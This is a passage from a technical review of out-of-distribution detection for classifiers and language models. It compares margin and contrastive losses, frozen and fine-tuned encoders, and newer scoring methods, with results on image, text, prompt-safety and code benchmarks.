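Masana and colleagues note that earlier work also found lower accuracy with this kind of training. They suggest a network with two branches that share their first layers, one trained with cross-entropy and the other with the pairwise loss. Zhou and colleagues use a simpler version, applying both losses to the same embedding.

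The two losses should rarely conflict when the classes are easy to separate, since tight clusters in different places bring both close to zero. Mislabeled examples are more of a problem. Suppose someone has labeled a clearly positive review negative. Cross-entropy pushes its embedding toward the negative class with a force that is at most the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. The attraction term's force is proportional to the distance, so it has no upper limit. A large $\lambda$ could therefore make the network fit wrong labels more closely and do worse on new reviews.

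Adding a contrastive loss can lower accuracy even when cross-entropy is kept. In a comparison by Ming and colleagues, adding the SimCLR loss to cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.6% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100. Unlike the margin loss, SimCLR doesn't use class labels, so it pushes apart images of the same class, which works against classification.

Another way to protect accuracy is to keep the detection loss away from the final layer. In BootOOD, Wang and colleagues train the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy and add a small output layer that learns the lengths of artificial OOD embeddings. They discard this layer after training. Accuracy went from 95.2% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10, from 77.2% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.4% to 86.6% on ImageNet-200. The improvement on CIFAR-100 could partly come from extra training, because BootOOD starts from pretrained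 networks. But removing the losses on embedding length lowered accuracy by 1.3%, so those losses seem to account for much of the improvement.

### Fitting the classifier afterwards

CIDER and SupCon don't train a final classification layer, so Ming and colleagues measured accuracy by fitting a linear classifier to the trained network's embeddings.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
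| Cross-entropy | 94.2% | 74.6% |
| SupCon | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| CIDER | 94.6% | 76.1% |

CIDER is about one point more accurate than SupCon on CIFAR-100. The comparison with cross-entropy is less fair, because the contrastive networks trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for only 200. Wang and colleagues note that CIDER's official code cannot evaluate accuracy, and they leave CIDER's accuracy blank in their benchmark table.

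The compactness loss alone gave an accuracy of 75.3% on CIFAR-100. The dispersion loss alone gave 2.0%, compared with 1% for random guessing, so it contributes to accuracy only when combined with the compactness loss.

Two differences may explain why CIDER stayed accurate without cross-entropy when the pairwise loss of Masana and colleagues did not. First, CIDER's compactness loss, like cross-entropy, uses a softmax over the classes, so it trains the network to choose the correct one. Second, CIDER applies its losses after two further layers, which reduce each embedding to 128 numbers. The linear classifier uses the embedding from before those layers, and that embedding can keep details that the losses would otherwise remove.

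A more recent comparison also favors contrastive training when data is plentiful. In *Variational Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks and found that SupCon was more accurate than cross-entropy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on ImageNet.

With little data, the order reverses. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, trained ResNet-50 from scratch on only 2,000 images:

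| Training images | Cross-entropy | SupCon |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.2% | 23.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 24.9% | 20.5% |

They attribute SupCon's poor results to the small number of examples per class. With 2,000 training images, CIFAR-100 has only 20 per class, and a batch of 100 contains about one image of each, so most comparisons are between images of different classes. The smallest training set Zhou and colleagues used, TREC-10, has 4,907 questions in six classes, and their network was pretrained on a large amount of text. Their results therefore don't show how the margin loss would affect accuracy with a few dozen examples per class.

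### Choosing the weight of the margin loss

Zhou and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ by checking accuracy and the contrastive loss on ID validation data. They don't explain why RoBERTa needed a weight of 2 and BERT only 0.2, but the scale of the embeddings may be one reason. The margin loss grows with the square of that scale, so if BERT's embeddings were about three times as large as RoBERTa's, its loss would be about ten times as large and would need only a tenth of the weight.

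ID validation data can be used to rule out a $\lambda$ that harms the classifier, but not to find which of the remaining values is best for detection. The margin loss barely changes accuracy. SST-2 has 872 validation sentences, so each one accounts for 0.11 points of validation accuracy, which is about the difference in test accuracy with and without the margin loss.

The contrastive loss does change with $\lambda$, but a lower loss doesn't always mean better detection. In the earlier example with cats and trucks, reducing the weight on snout length lowered the attraction term and left the two classes just as easy to tell apart. The change would look good on both validation measures, although it made the unknown dogs much harder to detect.

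A known class can stand in for OOD data during tuning. With 20 newsgroups, someone could train on 19 of them with several values of $\lambda$, choose the value whose model best detects the twentieth, and then retrain on all 20. The chosen value might depend heavily on which newsgroup is held out, so it would be safer to repeat this with several. Zhou and colleagues object that an earlier detector, which also splits the training classes into known and unknown, requires training several models and can't handle two-class tasks. Both objections apply here too. For example, removing one of the two classes in SST-2 would leave nothing to classify.

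In one experiment, accuracy would have led to the right weight. Wang and colleagues varied the maximum weight of BootOOD's OOD loss on CIFAR-100 and measured the changes relative to their default of 0.1:

| Weight | Change in accuracy | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| 0.1 | – | – |
| 0.2 | −1.2% | −0.8% |
| 0.5 | −1.4% | −1.3% |

Accuracy and AUROC rank the four weights in the same order. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one method on one dataset, where accuracy varied by more than a percentage point. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, accuracy provides almost no guidance.

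### What tight clusters can lose

A loss can improve accuracy on the training classes and still make the embeddings less useful for other tasks. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine losses. Seven of the eight alternatives to softmax cross-entropy gave significantly higher accuracy.

They then reused the networks for eight other image datasets, both by fitting a new linear classifier to the fixed network's features and by retraining the whole network. The table compares ordinary cross-entropy with cosine softmax, which is the CosFace loss without its margin and so closely resembles CIDER's compactness loss.

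| Test | Cross-entropy | Cosine softmax |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| Car models, new linear classifier | 60.3% | 36.7% |
| Car models, whole network retrained | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Food, new linear classifier | 74.6% | 62.0% |
| Food, whole network retrained | 88.2% | 88.3% |

Cosine softmax raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 points but lowered accuracy at identifying car models by almost 24 points when only the linear classifier was retrained. Kornblith and colleagues trace both effects to class collapse. The losses that raised ImageNet accuracy also separated the classes more and reduced the variation within them. ImageNet mostly groups cars by broad type, so a network can discard the differences between similar car models without making more mistakes on ImageNet.

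Retraining recovered the lost accuracy on car models and food. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss mainly affected the last third of the network, while the earlier layers were similar for all nine losses. Those earlier layers evidently contained the detail that the final embedding had lost. Averaged over the eight datasets, the retrained networks reached 86.2% accuracy with cross-entropy and 85.1% with cosine softmax, and most of that gap came from SUN397, a scene dataset.

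SupCon has a similar weakness on scenes. *Variational Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports 58.0% accuracy on SUN397 for SupCon and 63.5% for SimCLR. Averaged over 12 datasets, the gap was only 0.6 points, and SupCon was four points ahead on breeds of cats and dogs.

The sentiment classifier would have this problem if the company later wanted to separate mild praise from enthusiasm. Both kinds of review are positive, so the attraction term pulls their embeddings together. If the embeddings no longer distinguish them, the company will have to retrain more of the network than the final layer.

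An unknown class poses much the same problem for a detector, which also has no labeled examples of that class. The evidence for this is indirect because Kornblith and colleagues did not test OOD detection and left out losses with an explicit margin.

### Accurate classifiers and unknown classes

Better class separation does not seem to always come at the expense of detecting unknown classes. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) studied the task of classifying inputs from known classes and rejecting all others. They found that a network's ability to decide which inputs to reject was highly correlated with its accuracy on the known classes. The correlation held across different losses and architectures, and on ImageNet as well as the smaller standard benchmarks.

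They then used this correlation to improve a simple detector, which flags an input when its largest logit is low. Making the underlying classifier more accurate was enough to give the best results to date on several benchmarks. Raising the classification accuracy of the best existing method also improved its detection, but the two methods then performed almost equally well.

These results are compatible with those of Kornblith and colleagues. A much more accurate network has probably learned better features of many kinds, including some that unknown classes lack or share only in part. But the losses that Kornblith and colleagues compared differ by less than a point in accuracy on the same architecture, and a loss can make a gain that small by discarding detail.

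Zhan and colleagues also improved accuracy and detection together, without a contrastive loss. Their loss takes the probability that the classifier gives an example's correct class and divides it by the sum of the probabilities that all examples in the batch get for that class:

$$L_{GenCE} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(y_i \mid x_j)}$$

A classifier can't lower the loss by giving every image a high probability of being a cat, because the denominator rises too. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the loss raised accuracy from 72.5% to 76.6%. The OOD tests used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and scored inputs by the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. AUROC rose from 86.2% to 87.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.4% to 94.9% on house numbers.

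The correlation is much weaker among the other losses tested. A variant of cross-entropy designed to tolerate wrong labels was the least accurate of the six losses with ResNet-50 on both small CIFAR-10 training sets. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 86.6%, slightly above that of ordinary cross-entropy, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

Detection can also improve while accuracy stays the same. In the main experiment of Zhou and colleagues, the margin loss removed most of the remaining detection errors with no overall change in accuracy. But their OOD texts came from other tasks, while Vaze and colleagues studied unknown classes. When Zhou and colleagues held out a class, the margin loss raised AUROC by only about one point, and a more accurate cross-entropy classifier might have done the same. A fair test of a new loss for unknown classes therefore needs a cross-entropy baseline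 of equal accuracy. On CIFAR-100, CIDER is 1.5 points more accurate than its cross-entropy baseline, and whatever made it more accurate, such as longer training, may also have improved its detection.

### Valid inputs that get no answer

A detector whose threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs leaves the other 5% unanswered. On the SST-2 test set, that is about 91 of the 1,821 reviews, compared with two extra mistakes by the model trained with the margin loss.

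The effect on users depends on which reviews the detector rejects. With a classifier that is 96.3% accurate, the possibilities are:

| Rejected reviews | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones the classifier gets right | 91.3% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| A random 5% | 91.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| All the classifier's mistakes, then others | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

Even in the best case, fewer reviews get a correct answer than without the detector, although none gets a wrong one. A distance score is unlikely to come close to this. Masana and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from the "reject option", which declines to classify an input when no label is certain enough but assumes that the input belongs to a known class. A sarcastic review can land in the middle of the positive cluster, so the classifier mislabels it and the detector accepts it. The detector might also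 reject a review in verse that the classifier labelled correctly.

The margin loss can also reduce how many valid inputs are rejected, because a detector that separates ID and OOD inputs better can use a looser threshold. As a rough model, suppose the scores of ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. In the main experiment of Zhou and colleagues, the margin loss lowers FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7%, which under this model means that the distance between the two means grows from 3.1 to 3.8 standard deviations. The model predicts AUROCs of 98.6% without the margin loss and 99.6% with it, close to the measured 98.5% and 99.5%. If the detector with the margin loss used a threshold that again missed 7.3% of OOD texts, it would reject only about 1% of valid inputs instead of 5%. This reduction of about four percentage points is far larger than any change in accuracy from the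 margin loss.

The looser threshold matters most when OOD inputs are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, 100 of them OOD, the detector with the usual threshold caught 98 OOD messages and rejected 495 valid reviews. Leaving aside any mistakes it prevents on valid reviews, the detector is worth using only if answering an OOD message does at least five times as much harm as leaving a review unanswered. With the looser threshold, it would catch about 93 OOD messages and reject about 103 reviews, so it would be worth using if the two harms were about equal.

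The benefit almost disappears when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. When Zhou and colleagues held out a newsgroup, the margin loss reduced FPR95 from 74.1% to 72.7%. By the same calculation, a detector that missed as many unknown posts as before would still reject 4.6% of valid posts, down from 5%.

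## Whether pretrained models still need the loss

A pretrained Transformer may already have the features the margin loss is meant to provide, because it has learned from far more text than any film review dataset contains.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained encoders with and without the loss. The figures are FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score, averaged over their four ID datasets.

| Encoder | Cross-entropy | With margin loss | Share of errors removed |
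|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 21.5% | 8.1% | 62% |
| BERT-large | 13.3% | 3.9% | 71% |
| RoBERTa-base | 9.3% | 2.0% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-large | 7.3% | 1.7% | 77% |

RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT and started from a better baseline, so it had less room to improve. The loss lowered FPR95 by 13.4 points for BERT-base but only 5.6 points for RoBERTa-large. However, it removed at least as large a share of RoBERTa-large's errors, so better pretraining did not make the loss redundant. RoBERTa-base with the loss even outperformed RoBERTa-large without it.

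All four encoders went through fine-tuning before the test, so the comparison doesn't show how well they could detect OOD texts beforehand.

### Detection with a frozen encoder

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested a frozen, pretrained RoBERTa-base. They scored new texts by the Mahalanobis distance of their embeddings. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model with cross-entropy alone and with cross-entropy plus SupCon, and included the method of Zhou and colleagues.

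The table gives FPR95 with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data.

| OOD texts | Frozen | Cross-entropy | SupCon | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 0.0% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.0% | 28.5% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| NewsCategory (news) | 0.0% | 23.4% | 21.9% | 38.3% |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 0.0% | 18.9% | 23.0% | 0.5% |
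| Average of all seven OOD sets | 0.2% | 19.2% | 18.5% | 15.5% |

The frozen encoder was nearly perfect. Among the fine-tuned models, the margin loss had the best average, but its FPR95 was close to zero on three OOD sets and worse than cross-entropy's on three others. Its results also depended heavily on the score. With a nearest-neighbor score, its average FPR95 was 61.3%, compared with 28.1% for cross-entropy. Computing that score involves rescaling every embedding to length 1, which may discard some of the separation that the margin loss creates.

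The angles between embeddings help explain the frozen encoder's success. Before fine-tuning, the means of the 20 newsgroups were 1.5° apart on average, and a typical post was 4.3° from the mean of its group. All the posts formed one tight cluster, and texts from elsewhere lay outside it. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the group means were about 90° apart. According to Uppaal and colleagues, OOD texts then fall between the groups they most resemble, where they are harder to detect with a distance score. The case for the margin loss depends on the opposite assumption, that empty space between the classes makes unknown inputs easier to detect.

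The train question from the running example looks nothing like a film review, so a frozen encoder should easily separate the two. "The film runs for 112 minutes" is harder to separate from reviews because it probably falls inside the single cluster of texts about films.

Uppaal and colleagues tested this harder case by splitting the classes of NewsCategory, a news dataset, into two sets. The OOD classes included sports, travel and science. The frozen encoder's AUROC was 55.0%, barely better than chance. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised it to 88.7%, and fine-tuning with SupCon raised it to 87.7%. With a nearest-neighbor score, the frozen encoder reached 81.6% and the cross-entropy model reached 92.4%. They did not test the margin loss on this split.

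Longer fine-tuning has opposite effects in the two situations. The table shows FPR95 with cross-entropy and the Mahalanobis score:

| Epochs of fine-tuning | 20 Newsgroups, RTE as OOD | IMDB, SST-2 as OOD | NewsCategory, unseen classes as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 93.9% |
| 1 | 22.1% | 25.4% | 62.6% |
| 5 | 24.3% | 47.8% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 28.5% | 61.8% | 47.9% |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early to balance detection against accuracy. On IMDB, stopping after one epoch barely lowers accuracy, which was 93.8% then and 93.9% after ten. On 20 Newsgroups, it lowers accuracy by almost seven points, and most of the decline in detection has already happened by the end of that epoch. On NewsCategory, it would lower accuracy from 89.0% to 74.5% and make unseen classes harder to detect.

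Most of these results come from a single run. Uppaal and colleagues report averages over three runs for two of the OOD sets, but the averages match the single-run figures to three decimal places for every model. Such a match would be very unlikely if the models had been fine-tuned separately for each run, so the averages give little idea of how much the results vary.

### What fine-tuning removes

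In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied the two kinds of shift separately and included the margin loss in both tests. For non-semantic shift, they used known classes from a new source, such as IMDB reviews given to a classifier trained on SST-2. For semantic shift, they held out some classes from two news datasets and two datasets of requests to digital assistants. The figures are FPR95 for RoBERTa-base with the Mahalanobis score, averaged over five seeds.

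| Encoder | Known classes, new source | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Cross-entropy and SupCon | 82.6% | 38.2% |
| Cross-entropy and margin loss | 51.7% | 37.6% |

The margin loss greatly improved detection of new sources but slightly worsened detection of unseen classes. Zhou and colleagues define OOD by unseen classes, so they designed the loss for the case where it did worse. Their own results were similar, in that the loss helped a great deal with texts from other tasks and very little with held-out classes. Much of the gain in their main experiment may therefore have come from differences in source and style.

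Whether this improvement is useful depends on the classifier. Chen and colleagues argue that accuracy tends to drop considerably on texts from a new source, so rejecting them is a sensible precaution. Rejecting the Yelp reviews that Arora and colleagues tested would do more harm than good, because their SST-2 classifier handled them as well as film reviews.

Chen and colleagues attribute the damage from fine-tuning to the loss of general linguistic features. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences 19, so length alone nearly separates the two datasets, but a network doesn't need to represent length to classify sentiment. To test whether fine-tuning removes such features, they saved copies of the network while fine-tuning it on SST-2 and trained small classifiers on each copy's embeddings. One classifier predicted sentence length, and the other predicted whether two neighboring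 words had been swapped. Both became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews also fell, while accuracy on SST-2 generally rose.

This is only a correlation, so they also tried three ways of preserving the pretrained features:

| Fine-tuning method | New source | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| An optimizer that keeps weights near their pretrained values | 78.4% | 33.1% |
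| A tenfold learning rate for the final layer | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Training the final layer first, then the whole network | 60.3% | 41.6% |

All three methods lowered FPR95 on new sources, which supports the explanation. None did as well on those sources as the margin loss, whose FPR95 was 51.7%. The third method came closest, but it was also worse than the margin loss on unseen classes.

The paper's own detector, GNOME, avoids the trade-off by combining a distance score from the frozen encoder with one from the fine-tuned encoder. Its average FPR95 over the eight tests was 8.1 points lower than the best earlier method's. On two further tests with texts from other tasks, where both kinds of shift occur together, it reduced the average by 4.9 points.

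A simpler combination would flag a text if either score is too high. If each detector rejects 2.5% of valid texts, the two together reject at most 5%.

### Scores on unchanged language models

The margin loss needs class labels, which a model that writes summaries or answers questions doesn't have. Two detectors from 2026 leave the language model unchanged and learn only how to score its embeddings.

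A Transformer computes one embedding per token, which is a word or piece of a word. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging these embeddings into a single vector can hide an anomaly. In its toy example, every ID text has one token embedding near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

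AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction $w$ and token embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_S$, it computes

$$p_w = \sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s\,(w \cdot z_s) \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\, w \cdot z_t}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favor tokens that point along $w$. In the toy example with $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the two tokens of an ID text have dot products of 2 and −2 with $w$. The first gets about 98% of the weight, so $p_w$ is about 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text have a dot product of 0, so $p_w$ is 0. The detector compares $p_w$ with the same quantity $m_w$ computed over all the training tokens, and adds up the squared differences over several directions. With $\beta = 0$ and as many directions as dimensions, the distance is the Mahalanobis distance between averages.

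Training minimizes this distance on ID texts:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{w}\left(p_w(x_i) - m_w\right)^2 - \sum_{w} \log \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Without the last term, the detector could make every distance zero by shrinking all the directions to zero, much as a network trained only with attraction can collapse.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a summarization model trained on BBC articles, using articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat conversations as the OOD texts. Average FPR95 was 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance between averages, 27.8% for the best earlier method and 4.7% for AP-OOD. On a translation model, AP-OOD improved on the best earlier method by much less, from 77.1% to 70.4%. Better use of a fixed model's embeddings can therefore produce gains as large as those from the margin loss, at least for texts from a new source.

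Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, apply OOD detection to unsafe prompts. Their method, T3, models only ordinary, safe prompts and flags whatever departs from them. It works as follows:

1. Three unmodified sentence encoders compute embeddings for a reference set of safe prompts and for the new prompts.
2. For each encoder, T3 computes four numbers that describe how a new prompt's neighborhood overlaps with those of the reference prompts.
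3. A statistical model, fitted to these numbers for safe prompts, produces the OOD score.

T3 trains neither the encoders nor a classifier of harmful text. On OffensEval, a dataset of offensive tweets, T3 had an AUROC of 99.4%. It wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of the tweets. Ganguly and colleagues call this rate FPR@95, but it corresponds to the reversed measure that Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues call FAR95.

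The safe prompts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants, so T3 may partly be detecting the difference between instructions and tweets. It did much worse on XSTest, which contains safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. Its AUROC was 58.0% or 67.9%, depending on the statistical model, while DuoGuard, a specialized safety classifier, reached 84.2%. A dangerous request in plain language can be typical as text, which makes it as hard for a frozen encoder to detect as an unseen class from a familiar source.

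Ganguly and colleagues also include CIDER in their comparison and report AUROCs of 68% to 79% on six toxicity datasets. They adapted it to the embeddings of an existing encoder, so these results don't show how well an encoder trained with CIDER's losses would perform.

### Which score suits a pretrained network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared OOD scores on already trained image classifiers. They grouped the OOD images into near, mid and far by their distance from the training images in the embedding space of another pretrained model. On convolutional networks trained from scratch, scores based on logits did best for near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the images grew less similar to the training images.

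The scores ranked differently on pretrained Vision Transformers after fine-tuning. Scores that measure how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the training embeddings were among the best at every distance. The transformers were also much further from neural collapse. Their architecture differs too, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

Choosing scores from collapse measurements worked well between two convolutional networks but not on the fine-tuned Transformers, where a random shortlist of the same size did about as well. Someone who fine-tunes a Transformer with the margin loss therefore can't rely on this method to choose a score. The loss might also change the ranking of the scores, since it pushes the network toward collapse, but the study does not cover supervised contrastive training.

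### Contrastive training for code models

In *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yan, Duong and colleagues (2025) did train the representation. They fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, a Transformer pretrained on programs and their comments, on pairs of comments and code from GitHub. In one test, the OOD pairs were questions and code answers from the programming site Stack Overflow.

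Their first method, COOD, trains only on ID pairs. Its contrastive loss raises the cosine similarity between each comment and its own code relative to the other pairings in the batch. The detector flags a pair if its similarity is low. COOD+ adds a margin, so that a correct pairing must score at least 0.2 higher than each incorrect one. It also trains on a few OOD pairs, whose similarity must stay below 0.2, and trains a classifier to separate OOD from ID pairs.

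Yan and colleagues had to turn code search into a classification task to use the loss of Zhou and colleagues. In this task, the model decides whether a comment matches the code. The table gives AUROC on the pairs from Stack Overflow.

| Training and score | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| SupCon, Mahalanobis | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Margin loss, Mahalanobis | 53.1% | 50.4% |
| Margin loss, energy | 82.6% | 83.4% |
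| COOD | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| COOD+ | 98.8% | 99.3% |

The combination that worked best for Zhou and colleagues performed close to chance here. One possible reason is that the "does not match" class can contain almost any comment paired with almost any code, so pulling its members together may teach the network to ignore what the code is about. The table has no results for a frozen encoder or a model trained with cross-entropy alone, so it doesn't show whether the margin loss made detection worse or the Mahalanobis score was already poor on this task.

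COOD could not detect wrongly used variables, with an AUROC of 49% in both Python and Java. COOD+ reached 97.9% in Python and 91.1% in Java, but 1% of its training data was bugs of this kind. The contrastive part of COOD+ alone had an AUROC of only 52.6% on the Python bugs, while the OOD classifier reached 95.7%. Nearly all of this improvement therefore came from the examples of bugs and the classifier trained on them.

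### When fine-tuning with the loss is still useful

A frozen encoder can't replace the fine-tuned classifier without losing accuracy. When Uppaal and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a new final layer on 20 Newsgroups, accuracy reached about 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after 10 epochs of fine-tuning the whole network. A company that wants both good accuracy and a frozen detector has to run each message through two encoders, which roughly doubles the computation.

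The margin loss is most useful when there is room for only one encoder. It barely changes accuracy and adds no computation when classifying a message. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it had the lowest average FPR95 of any single-encoder method, at 44.6%, compared with 57.4% for cross-entropy and 50.3% for the frozen encoder, all using the Mahalanobis score.

The case for the margin loss is much weaker when a second, frozen encoder is available. The frozen encoder detects texts from new sources better than an encoder fine-tuned with the margin loss, and ordinary cross-entropy was slightly better than the margin loss on unseen classes. Fine-tuning is worthwhile if the unknown inputs will mostly be new topics from a familiar source, but there is little evidence that the margin loss adds anything.

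These recommendations rest mainly on RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters. None of the studies discussed here compares frozen, cross-entropy fine-tuned and margin-loss fine-tuned versions of a recent large embedding model. Such a comparison would need separate tests for new sources and unseen classes, with several scores for each model. It should also pair the frozen encoder with each fine-tuned one, to test whether the margin loss still improves detection when the general features remain available.
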